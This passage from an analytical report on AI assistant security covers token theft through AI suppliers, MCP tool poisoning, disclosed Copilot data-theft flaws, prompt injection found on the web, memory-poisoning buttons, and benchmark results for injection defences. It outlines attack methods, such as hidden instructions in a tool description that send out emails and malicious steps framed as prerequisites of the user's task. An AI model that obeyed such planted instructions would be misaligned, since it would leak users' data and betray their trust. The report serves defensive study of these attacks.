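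When a request arrives with a token, Google checks that the token is valid and covers the request. It does not ask for a password or a second factor, because the employee supplied those when she consented. A thief with a copy of the token can therefore do whatever the tool could do. To renew access, the thief usually also needs the tool's own credentials, but these tend to be on the same servers as the token. Yagub Rahimov, who runs the security company Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that an attacker uses the token "exactly as it was permitted to be used".

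The damage depends on how much access the employee allowed. It also depends on how many customers the supplier has, since one break-in at a popular supplier can give an attacker tokens for hundreds of companies.

#### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce records. Although Drift serves visitors more than employees, it held the same kind of token as a workplace assistant's connector.

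Intruders first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025. According to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they downloaded code, added a guest user, and later reached Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS), where they obtained the customers' tokens. CyberScoop notes that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

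From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export data from Salesforce, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an account by Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the thieves did not necessarily take data from all of them.

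The thieves stole the customer records partly to find passwords and keys to other services, such as AWS and the data platform Snowflake, and they searched the data for these after each export.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the fullest account by a victim. It used Drift on its website and Salesforce for customer support. On 12 August someone logged in to its Salesforce system with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of record in it. Over the next two days the intruder studied how the support system worked and how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 16 August the intruder counted the support cases. The next day the intruder copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from other logs.

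Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August. An alarm for large exports would have given its staff about three minutes to react. They would have had a better chance of catching the attack during the attacker's four and a half days of preparation, if anybody had been watching for a chat tool that suddenly queried account limits.

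Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had used them. A company that had never heard of Drift could still have lost a key in this theft if it had pasted one into a Cloudflare support request.

On 9 August the thieves also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in what Google calls a very small number of Workspace accounts. Google's investigators confirmed this on 28 August and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as compromised.

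The thieves did not have to deceive the chatbot, and no language model misbehaved. A contact form without any AI would have been just as useful to them if it had held the same tokens. Drift is therefore much better evidence about what happens when a supplier of AI tools stores its customers' keys in one place than about the security of language models.

#### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

A company can lose data through a supplier even if it is not that supplier's customer. Context.ai, which makes AI agents for businesses, also offered consumers an "AI Office Suite", now discontinued. According to Context.ai's *Security Update*, at least one employee of Vercel, a platform for hosting websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself had no contract with Context.ai.

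Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware called Lumma Stealer, which infected Context.ai in about February 2026. Attackers then broke into the company's AWS systems and took its users' Google tokens. SANS Institute describes how they used the Vercel employee's token to take over that person's Google Workspace account. From there they moved into Vercel's internal systems.

Vercel (2026) disclosed the incident on 19 April. The attackers had accessed some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and can include passwords and keys. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the company encrypts all stored variables, but that the attackers had accessed those marked "non-sensitive". Like the labels on confidential email, this protection depends on someone classifying each item correctly.

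Context.ai points out that Vercel's own settings appear to have let one employee grant such broad access. The remark is self-serving, since Context.ai lost the tokens, but Vercel could have controlled that access. An administrator can restrict which outside applications employees may connect to their work accounts, and an "Allow All" request from an unknown product is easy to refuse.

Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, describes this as a decades-old kind of failure and says prompt injection was not the cause. Arcade has a commercial interest because it sells a product meant to address this problem, but its description matches the other accounts. AI mainly affected how much access the employee was willing to grant. An office assistant is more useful the more it can read, so a request for access to everything looks less suspicious from an assistant than from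 a calendar widget.

#### Limiting what a stolen token can do

Cloudflare recommends giving each application as little access as it needs and accepting its tokens only from expected network addresses. The address rule would have helped against the Drift thieves, whose traffic came partly from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. It would not stop a thief working from inside the supplier's systems.

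Cloudflare also began replacing the credentials of its connected services every week. The thief needed about four and a half days between the first login and the end of the export. If a weekly replacement fell at a random moment, the chance of its landing in that interval would have been

4.5 / 7 ≈ 0.64

or roughly two in three. A thief who knew about the schedule could work faster, however, and one who still had access to the supplier could steal the replacement too. Limiting the access itself is more dependable. Had Drift's token allowed it only to create new support cases, the thieves could have filed false ones but could not have copied the old.

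### Connectors that mix trust levels

Each connector in the Drift and Vercel thefts was dangerous by itself. Other risks arise only when an assistant has several connectors, because the model reads everything they return as a single text.

Many assistants now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, to connect to applications. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an assistant with an application, so linking 5 assistants to 20 applications could take 100 connections. With a common standard, it takes 25 pieces of software, one for each assistant and one for each application. The software on the application's side is called an MCP server.

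When the assistant connects, the server sends a list of tools, such as "search tickets" or "send message". Each has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a list of its inputs. The assistant's software puts these descriptions into the context so that the model can choose a tool. If the model picks one, the software sends the request to the server and adds the result to the context.

The model reads a tool's description, which comes from an outside supplier, before it does anything. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in that description. For example, a currency converter's description could tell the model to include the employee's latest emails as "background" with every conversion. The employee would see only a tool called "convert currency", and the emails would be sent out in a request that looks routine. A poisoned description may also influence how the model uses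 its other tools, even if nobody converts any currency, because it stays in the context with their descriptions. Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, but a filter that checks only emails and documents would miss it.

A malicious server can steal data without influencing the model. If employees send mail through it, the server handles every message and can keep a copy. Studying the model would not reveal the theft, because it happens in ordinary software. A later update can also make a server malicious after the company has approved it. A company can reduce these risks by allowing only servers that it has reviewed, fixing their versions, and reviewing them again whenever the code or the descriptions change.

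Connectors that aren't malicious can create a different problem when combined. For example, a software company's assistant might be able to read and reply to bug reports that anyone can post on a public page, and also read the company's private code. A stranger could then post a bug report containing instructions to look up something in the private code and publish it in a reply. Either connector alone would be reasonably safe, since the public page holds no secrets and outsiders cannot write to the private code. Together they supply all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and the assistant copies the private data to the public page.

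The number of possible routes grows quickly. If an assistant can read from and write to n applications, there are

n × (n − 1)

ways to carry data from one to another. Two applications give 2 routes and ten give 90. Most will be harmless, but a review that approves each connector separately examines ten things and none of the routes between them.

In AgentFlayer, Zenity's attack on ChatGPT, an outsider's document was in the same context as a tool for searching the victim's Google Drive. ForcedLeak mixed strangers' text with customer records inside a single application, so having few connectors does not remove the risk.

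Balashov and colleagues propose a rule that Copilot should refuse to combine an external email with internal files in the same query. They report that a prototype removed the EchoLeak route. The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to recognise a malicious email. But it would need to cover the whole conversation, not just one query, because earlier turns stay in the context and Nassi and colleagues' calendar attacks were delayed until the user's next message. It would also make Copilot much less useful in daily work. An employee could no longer ask whether a supplier's emailed invoice matches the contract on file, and companies connected these assistants to their data to answer questions like that.

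## How soon attacks came, how long fixes took, and what criminals used

Vendors have mostly kept such uses and fixed flaws one at a time as researchers reported them. Three intervals help to judge how well this approach keeps up with attacks: from an assistant's launch to the first published attack on it, from a private report of a flaw to its fix, and from a fix to the next attack of the same kind. Whether criminals used any of the flaws in the meantime is a separate question that requires different evidence.

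### From launch to first attack

The claim that attacks arrived within months of launch holds for Bing Chat, which Greshake and colleagues attacked within months of ChatGPT's release. It is only loosely true of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Rehberger and Bargury both showed Copilot leaking data in August 2024, at least seven months after its general release. Their demonstrations should count because in each of them an outsider used an email to take data from a company's assistant. Aim found EchoLeak in Copilot in January 2025, over a year after the general release.

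The time between a product's release and an attack on it is a poor measure of how well the product resisted attack, because it includes any time when nobody was trying. Aim's researchers took about three months to find EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot. If they had started on the day Copilot was released, they might have found it much sooner.

Assistants also keep gaining features, and each new feature can open them to new attacks. Slack AI began to read uploaded files in August 2024, and PromptArmor pointed out a probable attack that same month.

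### From report to repair

The dates of fixes are better documented, at least at Microsoft. Where a source gives only a month, or a period covering several reports, the last column shows the shortest and longest possible intervals.

| Attack | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 |
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 |
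| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | By 4 June 2026 | Early June 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 |
| ReLeak, generated file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 |
| ReLeak, image | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 |

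SiliconANGLE (2025) confirms that Aim reported EchoLeak in the same month it found the flaw. The Reprompt dates come from Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) and Alger's *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (2026) agree on both dates for CoSnitch. SearchLeak's report date is missing, but The Next Web says Microsoft assigned its CVE number on 4 June, and Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft 365* dates the fix to early June. Punto Informatico gives the period in which Cato reported the ReLeak flaws, but not the date of each report. Infosecurity Magazine gives a separate fix date for each flaw.

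EchoLeak probably took longer to fix than most similar flaws. Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, reports that the repair took nearly five months, which Adir Gruss of Aim considered unusually long. Microsoft apparently had a hotfix, or quick repair, by April, but delayed its release after its engineers found more flaws in May. The company had first tried to block the attack's routes in each affected application, but according to Kundu this failed because the model behaved unpredictably and there were too many routes to cover.

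Kundu's explanation is plausible given how the attack worked. Ravia says that Aim gave Microsoft several chains, and that his team found more vulnerabilities than the three in the main one. If Microsoft had closed only the Teams relay, an attacker could have switched to SharePoint. If it had closed both, the gap in link redaction would still have allowed a one-click version of the attack. A hotfix for the chain in Aim's demonstration would therefore have stopped little beyond the demonstration. However, Kundu does not explain why Microsoft did not release the April hotfix as a partial repair before the May discoveries.

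CoSnitch took far longer to fix, and neither Varonis nor Alger explains why. A single click on a link made the consumer version of Copilot read the victim's connected Gmail and send out what it found. In Varonis' test, that included an email containing a password.

Microsoft repaired the ReLeak flaw in the code interpreter the fastest. Its documentation already said that this environment blocked outgoing traffic, so the engineers may only have had to restore that rule. The other two ReLeak flaws involved services that have to fetch addresses, so a repair must distinguish harmful requests from useful ones. Infosecurity Magazine calls Microsoft's reaction "prompt", which describes the code interpreter repair better than the other two.

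Microsoft repairs Copilot on its own servers, so customers don't have to install an update, which would add to these intervals. But customers who had not heard of a flaw could do very little about it before the repair.

The table probably makes repairs look faster than they are. Researchers usually wait for the fix before they publish, so a flaw that Microsoft had known about for two years and never repaired would not appear in the table. The measured repair time can also depend heavily on the starting date. Microsoft repaired the gap in Copilot's audit log about six weeks after Zack Korman discovered it, but more than a year after Michael Bargury had reported it.

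### From repair to the next attack

How long a fix lasted depends on how narrowly one defines the attack. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, and Cato reported the ReLeak chains, which also began with an email and needed no click, 14 to 16 months later. Attackers' use of Bing as a relay reappeared much sooner. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, which used Bing this way, in early June 2026, and Cato reported its image chain, which most accounts say also used Bing, to Microsoft about seven to eleven weeks later.

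For links that carry a prompt, the next attack came before the previous one was fixed. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, between 13 and 43 days before Microsoft finished fixing Reprompt. Microsoft also had earlier warnings from research on other companies' products. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) credits the security companies Tenable and LayerX with describing the same kind of link for ChatGPT and for Perplexity, an AI search service.

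For 441 days, from 31 August 2025 to 15 November 2026, Microsoft always had at least one data-theft flaw in a Copilot product that an outside researcher had reported and it had not finished fixing. Reprompt, open from the first of those dates, was still open when CoSnitch was reported. CoSnitch was still open at the time of the first ReLeak report, and the last ReLeak repair came on 15 November 2026. Individual customers may not have been at risk the whole time, because Reprompt and CoSnitch affected the consumer product and ReLeak the business one. Microsoft may also have weakened some of the attacks before it completed the repairs.

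These intervals depend on when researchers looked as well as on when the flaws appeared. Copilot may have been vulnerable to attacks by email during the 14 months between EchoLeak and ReLeak. Cato found ReLeak after it set AI agents to search for such flaws, and might have found something earlier if it had started earlier. But some of the exits may have been newer than EchoLeak, in which case there was less to find earlier.

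### What people outside research have tried

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, usually on the researcher's own accounts. An attempt means that somebody has planted instructions for other people's assistants to read, whether or not any assistant followed them. Confirmed harm means that an attack had a victim. EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak were all demonstrations, and nobody has reported criminal use of any of them. The thefts through Drift and Context.ai had victims, but the thieves used stolen tokens, not prompt injection.

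There is good evidence of attempts, most of it from the public web. In April 2026 Google described a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google first used software to find pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place, and people checked the results. The filtering was necessary because most initial matches were harmless, often articles and research papers about prompt injection.

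Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as a hidden request that AI agents change their tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add context to summaries, or to promote the owner's business over others. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude. It did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. A few pages told the reader's assistant to delete all files on the machine, which Google thought unlikely to work.

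Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would double in about seven and a half months. But Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,300.

The search could also miss attacks on workplace assistants for two reasons. First, Common Crawl contains public pages, whereas EchoLeak and ReLeak arrived by email, so the archive would not include a criminal's copy of either attack. Second, the first filter looked for familiar phrases. Aim's email avoided them and read like a note to a colleague, so the filter would probably have discarded it even on a public page.

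In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published the results of its own search of data collected by its products. The report describes 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the instructions. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. It contained 24 injections, all meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam. Other pages contained instructions for assistants to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes, delete a database or write the word "cabbage" five million times.

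Of Palo Alto Networks' detections, 28.6 per cent were meant only to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 per cent to destroy data and 9.5 per cent to get past AI content moderation. The company does not say how many detections there were. It could seldom see whether an injection had worked, so it grades severity by what the injection's author wanted. A hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if no system would obey it. The company concludes that people are "actively" using such attacks as weapons, but it knows of no confirmed case in which one fooled a working ad-checking agent. Its cases are good evidence of intent, though Google's more modest reading of similar material fits the evidence on results better.

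Two further reports describe attempts that look more like organised crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, much as Aim used a long email to get its text retrieved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections with aims including fraud and the theft of API keys. Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani said that a browser assistant that can only summarise is a low risk. Most of these pages target agents that can pay, run commands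 or hand over keys, so a workplace assistant that only answers questions would be a poor target.

#### Recommendations planted in memory

The attempts closest to the workplace came from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries.

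Companies usually delivered these instructions through a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to prefer it in future conversations. Some prompts also included whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to store. Several prompts concerned health or financial advice, and one came from a security vendor.

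These buttons combine two methods that researchers had shown separately: links that carry a prompt, and memory poisoning. Companies needed no skill to use them, because free software and website plug-ins produced the buttons. The makers of these tools advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory", an extension of the tricks websites have long used to rank higher in search engines.

Microsoft did not count how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The 50 prompts are therefore attempts with no confirmed harm. They may also be a small part of the total, since the buttons sit on websites and Microsoft looked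 at links in email.

Every company Microsoft identified was a real business, and many of them may have seen the buttons as marketing. The motive makes little difference to the person asking the assistant for advice, but it affects how well the finding supports predictions about crime. A business can plant a recommendation openly, at almost no cost, and gain from a slight bias in thousands of answers. A thief needs the assistant to find something valuable, a way to get it out, and a way to avoid being traced. The spread of planted recommendations is therefore weak evidence that theft through assistants is common.

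### What the lack of known victims is worth

For each named Copilot attack, the finders or the press report no known use by criminals, but some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and it could search its own servers' records for the attack. Cato said only that it was not aware of affected customers, and Varonis that it had seen no evidence of CoSnitch in use. Research teams cannot see into most companies' systems, so they would be unlikely to know if criminals had used an attack.

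How much comfort to take from silence depends on the chance that anyone would have noticed. Let p be the probability, judged beforehand, that criminals used a flaw before its repair, and d the probability that somebody would have detected and reported such use. If no report appears, the probability that they used it becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20 per cent. If detection is 90 per cent likely, silence lowers that to about 2 per cent. If detection is only 10 per cent likely, silence lowers it to about 18 per cent, so we learn almost nothing.

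Customers probably had little chance of detecting an attack. Copilot's audit log had gaps until August 2025. Varonis says that a change to the consumer Copilot's memory leaves no log entry that security tools would flag, and that the request carrying stolen data looks like any other request the assistant makes to fetch a page. Varonis sells monitoring and benefits from this claim, but the claim fits Aim's separate account of EchoLeak, in which Microsoft's own server made the last request.

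There are better reasons than the lack of reported attacks to think that p was also low. Aim, Varonis and Cato published after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, so criminals would have had to discover the flaws themselves to exploit them. CoSnitch was a partial exception, because Varonis' account of Reprompt had been public since January 2026, and anyone who read it had about seven months to look for another link that would run a prompt in the same product. Criminals also had easier options, such as the stolen tokens in the Drift case. Google similarly observes that injection used to be difficult and that hijacked assistants often failed to do what attackers wanted. It expects this to change as assistants become more capable and criminals automate more of their work.

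### Who looks, and what they publish

Nearly all the demonstrations come from people who stand to gain from them. Aim sold protection for AI products, as Cato does now. Varonis ends its account of CoSnitch by offering readers a product demonstration, and Palo Alto Networks lists the products that protect against the injections it found. The attacks on Copilot were real, since Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaws, but commercial interest affects which attacks people look for and how they describe them. For example, Varonis says CoSnitch steals data "from enterprises", although the flaw was in Copilot Personal, the consumer product. The attack could reach company data only if employees had connected work accounts to Copilot Personal or kept company material in other accounts they had connected.

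Researchers also prefer to test famous products, because a flaw in Copilot attracts more attention than the same flaw in a little-known assistant. The long list of Copilot attacks therefore doesn't prove that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, and it may be among the better tested. A small vendor with no published attacks may have a safe product, or researchers may never have tested it.

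Failed attacks are rarely published, because a team that spends three months on an assistant and finds nothing has little to report. Teams that succeed seldom say how many prompts they tried. The published cases can therefore show that attacks keep succeeding, but not what share of attempts succeed, which a company would need to know to estimate its own risk.

The press sometimes adds to the confusion between demonstrations and crimes. Fadilpašić's article on ReLeak reports no evidence of real attacks, but its headline refers to "hackers" and a "campaign" to steal victims' data, so anyone counting incidents from headlines would record ReLeak as a crime.

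Vendors' choices bias the record in the other direction. Customers know about the gaps in Copilot's audit log because Korman published them. The public CVE catalogue at first gave details of only one of the three ReLeak flaws.

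## Defences and what tests of them show

Controlled tests count every attempt, so they can show how often attacks succeed, which published demonstrations seldom do. But most of these tests measure a model or a filter in a simulated task rather than a complete product such as Copilot, so they are better evidence about a type of defence than about the risk to a particular company.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

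The simplest way to test a defence is to try a fixed list of malicious texts against it, usually ones that worked on older models, and count how many succeed. Attackers aren't limited to a fixed list, so in an adaptive test the attacker sees the result of each attempt, changes the text and tries again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests. One method was an automated search, in which a language model rewrote the texts that had come closest to working and the software kept the best versions for the next round. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model by rewarding it for success. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants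 collectively succeeded every time.

Two of the 12 defences dealt only with jailbreaking. These are the results for the other ten.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens the text | More than 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test task shows whether the text changes the model's behaviour | All |
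| MELON | A second run, without the user's request, shows which actions the text causes | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Spotlighting | Marks show the model which text to trust | More than 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | More than 95% |
| StruQ | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | All |
| Meta SecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |

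The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues did not test them all on the same tasks. Their attackers also had advantages, including plenty of computing power. In the classifier tests, they could see the classifier's confidence score after each try. An attacker who emails a Copilot user sees no such score, but can still rehearse on their own Copilot account. The AI agents that Cato used to find ReLeak show how fast such rehearsal can be.

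### Filters on incoming text

Input classifiers, such as Microsoft's XPIA classifier and Google's Model Armor, score how closely a text resembles known injections, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. Vendors can easily add such a filter without changing the main model.

Many of the texts that got past the classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' tests were not obviously harmful. Some were disguised as routine company rules, much as the EchoLeak email was disguised as a note to a colleague. The classifiers also raised more false alarms than the other defences, so there is little room to make them stricter.

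Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant reads a million items, of which 10 are malicious, and its filter catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless items. The filter then flags

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10

malicious items and

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

harmless ones, so only about one flagged item in a thousand is an attack. If the software discards everything it flags, 10,000 genuine messages and files go missing from the assistant's answers. If people check the flagged items instead, they have to read about a thousand for each attack they find. A higher threshold could cut the false alarms to 100, but it would also let more attacks through, and an attacker who can rehearse will look for exactly those.

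MELON is designed to detect injected instructions by their effect on the assistant rather than by how the text looks. It runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless one to summarise the retrieved material. If both runs produce the same tool call, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user. Attackers who knew the method got around it with text that made the model act differently when it was only summarising.

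Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, which made up most of the injections that Google found on the public web.

### Marking untrusted text

A document that passes the filter enters the context with everything else. Spotlighting adds marks that show the model where each piece of text came from and which parts to trust. Microsoft uses it alongside hardened system instructions and its Prompt Shields classifier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting's only overhead is a slightly longer context.

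Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1 per cent for fixed attacks against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. Contestants also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

One common trick was to present the malicious task as a step the assistant had to take before it could finish the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's request does not help against this, because the malicious step appears necessary to complete that request.

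### Training the model to resist

Developers also train models to put the vendor's rules above the user's request, and both above any command in a retrieved document. StruQ and Meta SecAlign did this with prepared examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign's developers reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Successful attacks on StruQ often imitated the vendor's instructions.

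Nasr and colleagues had seen this pattern in image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Developers made real progress only when they kept generating new attacks on the model during training.

OpenAI now takes that approach with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it uses in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, its most capable released model, resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks per query, up from 96.23 per cent. (A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model.) The attacks in this test also came from GPT-Red, so Astra may do worse against an attacker with a different style.

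### Contests and the number of attempts

Public contests bring in attackers whom the developer did not train its models against. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs one with support from AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

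In each scenario, an assistant was partway through a task, such as checking a user's email, and the contestant controlled one piece of text that the assistant would read. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to make the assistant take. A real attacker would usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their measured success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type.

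The published rates also understate how often assistants took the harmful action, because an attack usually counted only if the assistant's final answer hid it from the user as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice its published rate.

Attackers kept finding successful attacks on every model throughout the contest, and the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but those that succeeded against the weakest models seldom worked on the strongest. An attacker could therefore develop an attack against a resistant model and reuse it on others. One template, based on the claim that the model was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

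An attacker can also send more than one email. Suppose that an attack succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Real tries are not independent, as results for Claude Opus 4.5 in another Gray Swan benchmark show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one very strong attack, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If the tries had been independent, the formula would have given 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100. The likely reason for the gap is that some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. An attacker breaks the easy ones within a few tries, and the hard ones can hold out for many more.

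The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty in which people attack agents together with the software that runs them in production. The bounty should provide better evidence about finished products than tests of the model alone.

### Stronger attackers

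*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks contestants wrote for older models succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But reusing old attacks tests a new model only against a fixed list.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a new attacker. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see the best texts found so far. Each agent may test 20 texts per scenario, for a total of 320. The researchers switched off Google's safeguards outside the model and ran the attacker on 100 simulated tasks.

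Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, was the most resistant of the seven models tested. When Argon was also the attacker, it withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 of the 100 scenarios but all 320 attempts in only 66, so a test that stopped at 150 would have overstated its resistance.

The choice of attacker made an even bigger difference. Weaker Gemini models broke almost none of Argon's scenarios in 150 attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 73 to 77 per cent of the scenarios when Flash models attacked it, but only 34 per cent when Argon did. An unchanged model can therefore become less resistant after its release, because attackers gain access to better models.

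The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which companies can run themselves, each withstood at most 5 per cent of scenarios. A company that builds its own assistant on such a model has to rely much more on safeguards around the model.

The attacks in these tests aimed at harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose these goals to measure whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all, since a model might refuse a theft only because it recognises theft. The results may overstate how easily Argon would leak a confidential file. In a separate test with Google's outer safeguards on, a version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That test used other tasks and a different attacking model, so it doesn't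 show how much the safeguards helped.

### Results from developers' own reports

Developers publish many more figures than this table includes. The rows are not a ranking, because the attacker, the task and the number of attempts vary too much between them. "Safeguards" here means protections outside the model.

| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
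| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
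| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's GPT-Red test | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |

The news site VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 from Anthropic's system cards. The figures for Opus 5 come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

A single test result is a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, but most succeeded when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 attempts.

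Comparisons within one benchmark are safer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate for attackers given 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. It was 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. Anthropic published the figures for its competitors' models, but the benchmark belongs to an outside company.

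The type of attack matters too. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions hidden in compliance documents. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time on average, but attempts to extract data succeeded only 2 per cent of the time. The measured rate also depends on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports an average success rate of 19.6 per cent when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4 per cent when fixed rules did.

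The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. If n independent trials produce no success, a true rate of up to about

3 / n

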